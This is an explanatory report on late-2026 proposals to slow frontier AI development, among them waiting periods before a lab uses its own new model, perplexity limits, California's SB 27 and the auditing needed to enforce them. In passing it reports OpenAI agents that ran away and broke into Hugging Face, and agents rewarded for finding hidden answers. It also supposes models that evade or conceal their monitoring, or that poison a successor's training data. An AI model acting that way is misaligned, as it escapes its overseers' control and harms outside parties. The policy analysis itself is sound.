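Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued on 4 December that companies should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She points out that cryptographers trust a method because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical result to one country or a few companies. She still welcomes cooperation with security agencies and accepts that defenders may need time before details come out. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

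The best case for restriction starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Each new result adds to what spies could steal, and an idea is much easier to steal than a model's weights. A pause could leave less to steal while organisations replace their cryptography.

Both sides can therefore agree to keep the details private for a time, but they disagree about how soon others will find the same results. A pause could last through most of the migration if rivals need ten years, but if they need six months, it mainly stops American researchers from learning what their rivals will soon learn.

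Cryptographers have some evidence from earlier secrets:

| Discovery | Known in secret | Rediscovered in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method now called RSA | 1973, at the British agency GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974, at GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | By 1974, at IBM | About 1990 | About 16 years |

The longest gap is for an attack, which supports the case for restriction. The table also leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered yet, so the true average gap is probably longer. But all three cases come from a time when progress depended on a few people having the right idea.

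AI has probably shortened the wait before a third party finds such weaknesses. Two companies, each using its own models, found weaknesses separately within "recent months". This doesn't prove that a third party is close, because the two may have found different weaknesses and both have unusually capable models. Still, Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking suggests a wait of months or a few years rather than sixteen years, and few organisations can replace their cryptography that fast.

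A long pause would also delay the testing that the new methods need. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was just choosing replacements for the old ones. HAWK, for example, was designed to resist quantum computers, and Mythos Preview helped weaken it before anyone depended on it. So the evidence supports withholding details for a while and guarding them closely, but it gives much less support to stopping the research.

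The NSA may want more than a pause. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) lists reported options that include requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limiting what commercial users can ask models to do, and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. Castro, who writes for a technology think tank, argues that such rules would leave Americans more exposed by making weaknesses harder to find. This objection is strongest against the clearances, because they would shut out many foreign-born researchers and most academics. A first look would do less harm to research, provided the NSA couldn't use it to delay warning everyone else. Limits on commercial users would make attacks harder for a while, but they wouldn't apply to anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model.

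## Proposals to limit the use of unreleased models

The reported pause in cryptography research covered only one field at three companies, but by then people inside and outside those companies were asking for general rules on what a developer may do with a new model before anyone else can use it. Between June and December 2026 they proposed government tests, waiting periods, compulsory public release, ceilings on capability, caps on computing power and an outright ban. Most of the proposals focus on using a new model to build the next one, because a developer with a lead in AI research can use it to extend that lead.

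### Amodei's two plans

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States should regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Mythos Preview convinced Amodei that it was time for binding rules.

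Under his plan, an outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release, but only on one of those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The export order that took Fable 5 offline that month had no such protections.

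The comparison with aircraft fails because a frontier model can do harm before its release, as METR argued about the comparison with cars. The June plan concentrated on release, so a company whose model failed the tests might have kept using it to build the next one. That focus suits the fourth danger poorly, because automated AI research happens mostly inside AI companies.

Amodei closed this gap in his essay of 30 November, which called for companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. He would also let officials block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as sales, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

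Amodei's most original idea was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later make the wait much longer. He pointed out that AI companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme is recursive self-improvement without human involvement. A waiting period would slow such self-improvement without requiring officials to decide exactly where it begins. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

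### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can still use it. Parekh notes that Amodei called such steps experiments and did not promise to make them permanent (*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

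Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

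Two weeks is much less than Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure on AI companies, and Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any available delay, whatever its rivals do. But American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a long wait by Anthropic alone might do little except let another company take the lead.

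The wait also has to be long enough for problems to appear. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first sign of the runaway agents and the discovery that they had broken into Hugging Face. A 60-day wait would have barely covered that period, and a 14-day wait would have ended six weeks too early.

At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. From the public's point of view, the two policies work against each other, because a new model could help build its successor from the fifteenth day while customers might wait months to use it. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which would somewhat narrow the gap between internal use and public release.

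### How much time a wait buys

Häggström calculated how much time the 14-day rule would gain. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before it could no longer stop them, and that no progress would happen during the waits. The total would be

6 × 14 = 84 days.

With a 90-day wait it would be

6 × 90 = 540 days,

or almost a year and a half. Häggström considers the assumption of six generations generous. The assumption that no progress happens is more generous still, because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

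Suppose that each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 90-day wait, staff using the old model do work that would have taken 90 / 1.5 = 60 days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them 30 days. Over six generations the delay is

6 × (90 − 90/1.5) = 180 days,

a third of the simple total. The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would cost 45 days, so waiting periods slow a company more when its models improve faster.

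The AI Futures Project, which published Kokotajlo's post on secret AGI, has a much more detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used it to estimate the effects of Amodei's rule and of Anthropic's two voluntary steps. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

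| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Not given separately | Not given separately | 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | Not given |

Lifland assumed that the longer rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement of a model, which he calls generous. He also assumed that Anthropic would keep following the shorter rule throughout the period of rapid automation. His figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on AI greatly speeding up research soon, which the AI Futures Project expects and others doubt. If progress were slower, a company would lose less by using a model two months out of date, so the rule would cause less delay but would also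 be less needed.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because all other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" for a company in a close race. It may well hurt Anthropic while making little difference to when the world has to deal with dangerous AI.

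### Patel's rule

Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel proposed an amendment that would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He hoped that wide use would reveal alignment problems, alert governments to what was coming, and keep one company from gathering too much power in secret.

He would let companies build safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards, had been on sale for long enough.

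The proposed rules would have had very different effects on Anthropic in 2026. Suppose a simple waiting period had started on 24 February, when staff first got access to Mythos Preview.

| Rule | First day of use in capability research |
|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days of public release | Never for Mythos Preview, which had no general release; 7 September for Mythos 5 |

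The last date is counted from Fable 5's launch on 9 June. Excluding the 18 days the model spent offline moves it to 25 September. Patel's rule is therefore much stricter than Amodei's, mainly because the time a company spends preparing a release is added to the 90 days.

### Is a model too dangerous to sell also too dangerous to use?

Some employees thought their companies' best models were too dangerous for the public. Patel answers that such models must be even more dangerous as AI researchers. He compares keeping them for internal use to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it might bite someone in the park.

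The argument combines the risk that a stranger will misuse an obedient model with the risk that a model will misbehave whoever is using it. A model that always follows instructions but can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous on a public website, where a terrorist might find a jailbreak. It is much less dangerous when used only by a few hundred vetted engineers to speed up training code. A chatbot that sometimes cheats might do little harm to customers who give it no tools, but it might be a serious threat with access to the code that trains its successor. A model could therefore fail the test for public release and pass the one for internal research, or the reverse.

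Patel replies that the safeguards overlap. He argues that if a company cannot catch its model helping someone build a bioweapon, it cannot expect to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data for the next model. He calls the problems a company must solve before a public release "a subset" of those it must solve before letting the model build a successor.

The safeguards needed for public release and for internal use overlap only partly. A public model has to resist millions of people who may be trying to trick it, whereas most vetted staff are not trying to. A filter for pathogen requests detects a recognisable subject, but a monitor for sabotage has to detect a harmful change in ordinary-looking code, so a company could be good at one and bad at the other. A company can also restrict an internal model's permissions far more than most customers would accept.

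Patel is right when the company's real worry is losing control of the model, as it was for some of the employees who spoke to Axios. A company that withholds a model for that reason has no good argument for letting it write training code. But outsiders would have to know the reason, and if a rule treated loss of control and misuse differently, every company would prefer to say it feared misuse.

Anthropic released Fable 5 by blocking many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. This suggests that Patel's rule would not force companies that fear misuse to choose between research and safety. The example also suggests a loophole, since a company could comply by releasing a version so restricted or expensive that hardly anyone used it. The rule would need a minimum standard for what counts as a public release.

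### OpenAI's perplexity limits

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable models become, rather than what companies do with them. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers mostly draw on abilities that models acquire by learning to predict text. If so, a measure of how well a model predicts text can track its general intelligence.

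The test takes place after pretraining and before any further training. Testers give the model text it has never seen. For each token, the model has assigned some probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. With *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

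OpenAI uses its own unpublished code as the test text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

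He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, his example of sufficient progress is a successor to the software that reads a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Because the limit would apply during development, it would cover models that a company never meant to release. It would not narrow the gap between internal and public models that fall below the limit.

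Companies would have to agree quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes

0.06 / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years,

or less than five months. At the old rate it would have taken almost three years. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured the scores may have produced the shape of its curve, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern but doubts that it explains the trend.

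### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that using pretraining loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns later, especially through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese-language summary by oaoage, lists some of Kaplan's examples, which compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's own index of general capability.

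| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have missed most of the progress between those two models.

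Companies could also manipulate the score by changing how they train the model or format the test. Lastly, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's experience supports this objection, since the training that contributed to Internal Model 1 had rewarded some agents for finding hidden answers.

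In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with equal perplexity, general capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably put the freed computing power into later training, which would make the effect smaller. Even so, a limit that cut the speed by a quarter for two years would delay progress by six months, more than Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait.

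Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each company tests on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. An independent body could solve both problems by keeping a secret set of test text and dividing each model's total score by the number of characters instead of tokens. It would need access to every company's raw models.

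Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what the limit is meant to control, but it is much harder to measure than perplexity, partly because a model may hide it.

### Research caps, a pause and a ban

The AI Futures Project supports government power to block dangerous models but does not want to rely on it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), one of its writers argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might approve dangerous models. Blocking a finished model also does not protect against theft of the method for making it.

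Westover prefers rules that don't depend on judging each model. As a stopgap, companies might use only models at least six months old for AI research, or cut the computing power they use for it to zero or a small fraction of its end-of-2026 level. The cap on computing power would take effect at once because experiments need chips, while the waiting period would matter more once models do most of the research. These rules would sometimes delay a harmless model, but a regulator could apply them before the science of risk assessment is ready.

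A bill in the California legislature combines the two. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to frontier AI research. It would also stop them from using a model for that research until some time after they last changed its weights, though they could serve the model to customers in the meantime. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

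It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this would cover a company that has wealthy investors but no customers. But both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. With a wait of several months, the only large models available would be older ones. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained smaller model can probably already beat those, so companies could do their research with small, new models. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticism of this exemption more persuasive.

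The AI Futures Project sees such rules as a way to gain time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he believes that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose AI's benefits. Most of their disagreement comes from how hard they think alignment is. Amodei's measures might be nearly enough if solving alignment takes another year or two, but if it takes ten, both waiting periods and California's bill would be far from sufficient.

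The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Under the original act, keeping such a system secret would mean hiding a crime, so enforcement would require stronger inspection than any of the other proposals.

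### Detecting a breach

To enforce a waiting period, an inspector has to know that a model exists, when its wait began and how staff have used it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer establish the start date by sending an auditor a hash of the model's weights, like the hashes Anthropic published of its unpatched flaws. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The required wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already doing damage.

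Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so an auditor who could check the model on the company's servers could tell if the company had replaced the filed version with a better one. But hashes would not help the auditor find a model that the company never filed. The auditor would have to search for unfiled models in records of computing use, or hear about them from employees.

Checking what staff use a model for is even harder. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day rule, but a model that repairs monitoring software may also make training more reliable. It could also write training examples that make its successor both more honest and more capable. annawang's version avoids much of this problem by forbidding nearly all internal use, so almost any ordinary request in the logs would be a breach. However, staff would lose the new model for harmless work and have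 less chance to discover how it behaves in real use.

Some breaches would show up in a company's figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company's agents suddenly did far more research during a waiting period, inspectors would know where to look. Evaluators embedded in the company could check the figures, but the public might still have to trust the evaluators, as it had to trust METR when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research.

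Outsiders could check half of Patel's rule, because anyone can see how long a model has been on sale, but they could not see whether staff were secretly using a better one. OpenAI's limits would be harder to check because, as currently proposed, each company would measure its own models on its own private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject names an outside verifier.

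SB 27 would not require independent checks of companies' computing figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, a company could choose the counting method that made its research share look smallest. It could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model and benefit from the results. For each day of a violation, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. A daily fine based on revenue could be a serious deterrent, but only if violations were detected.

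### Rivals abroad

American rules would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, according to Parekh. By Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, the rule would use up between

3.5 / 12 ≈ 29% and 5 / 6 ≈ 83%

of the lead. Part of their progress comes from learning from American models, so they would probably slow down too. The United States could likely afford Amodei's rule, but not a much longer one without doing something about China.

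Patel's rule would also expose every new model to distillation by foreign companies. Even a public model that refused to do AI research would give them useful answers in mathematics, programming and science. Classifiers like Fable 5's make distillation harder. If they often failed, compulsory release would shorten the American lead while the 90-day wait held American companies back.

Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project wants an international agreement because it thinks many years are needed, more than any plausible lead would provide. If China refused an agreement, Westover's fallback would include sabotaging Chinese development to gain time for safety work.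 Announcing that option in advance might pressure China to negotiate, but it also gives China a reason to hide its projects.

Any agreement would need inspectors in both countries. They would face the same problems as inspectors in California, with less help from employees and more suspicion on each side. Large data centres are visible, so a limit on total computing power may be the easiest part to verify. A waiting period would be among the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to know what a particular model was doing inside a building that the other government might not let anyone enter.
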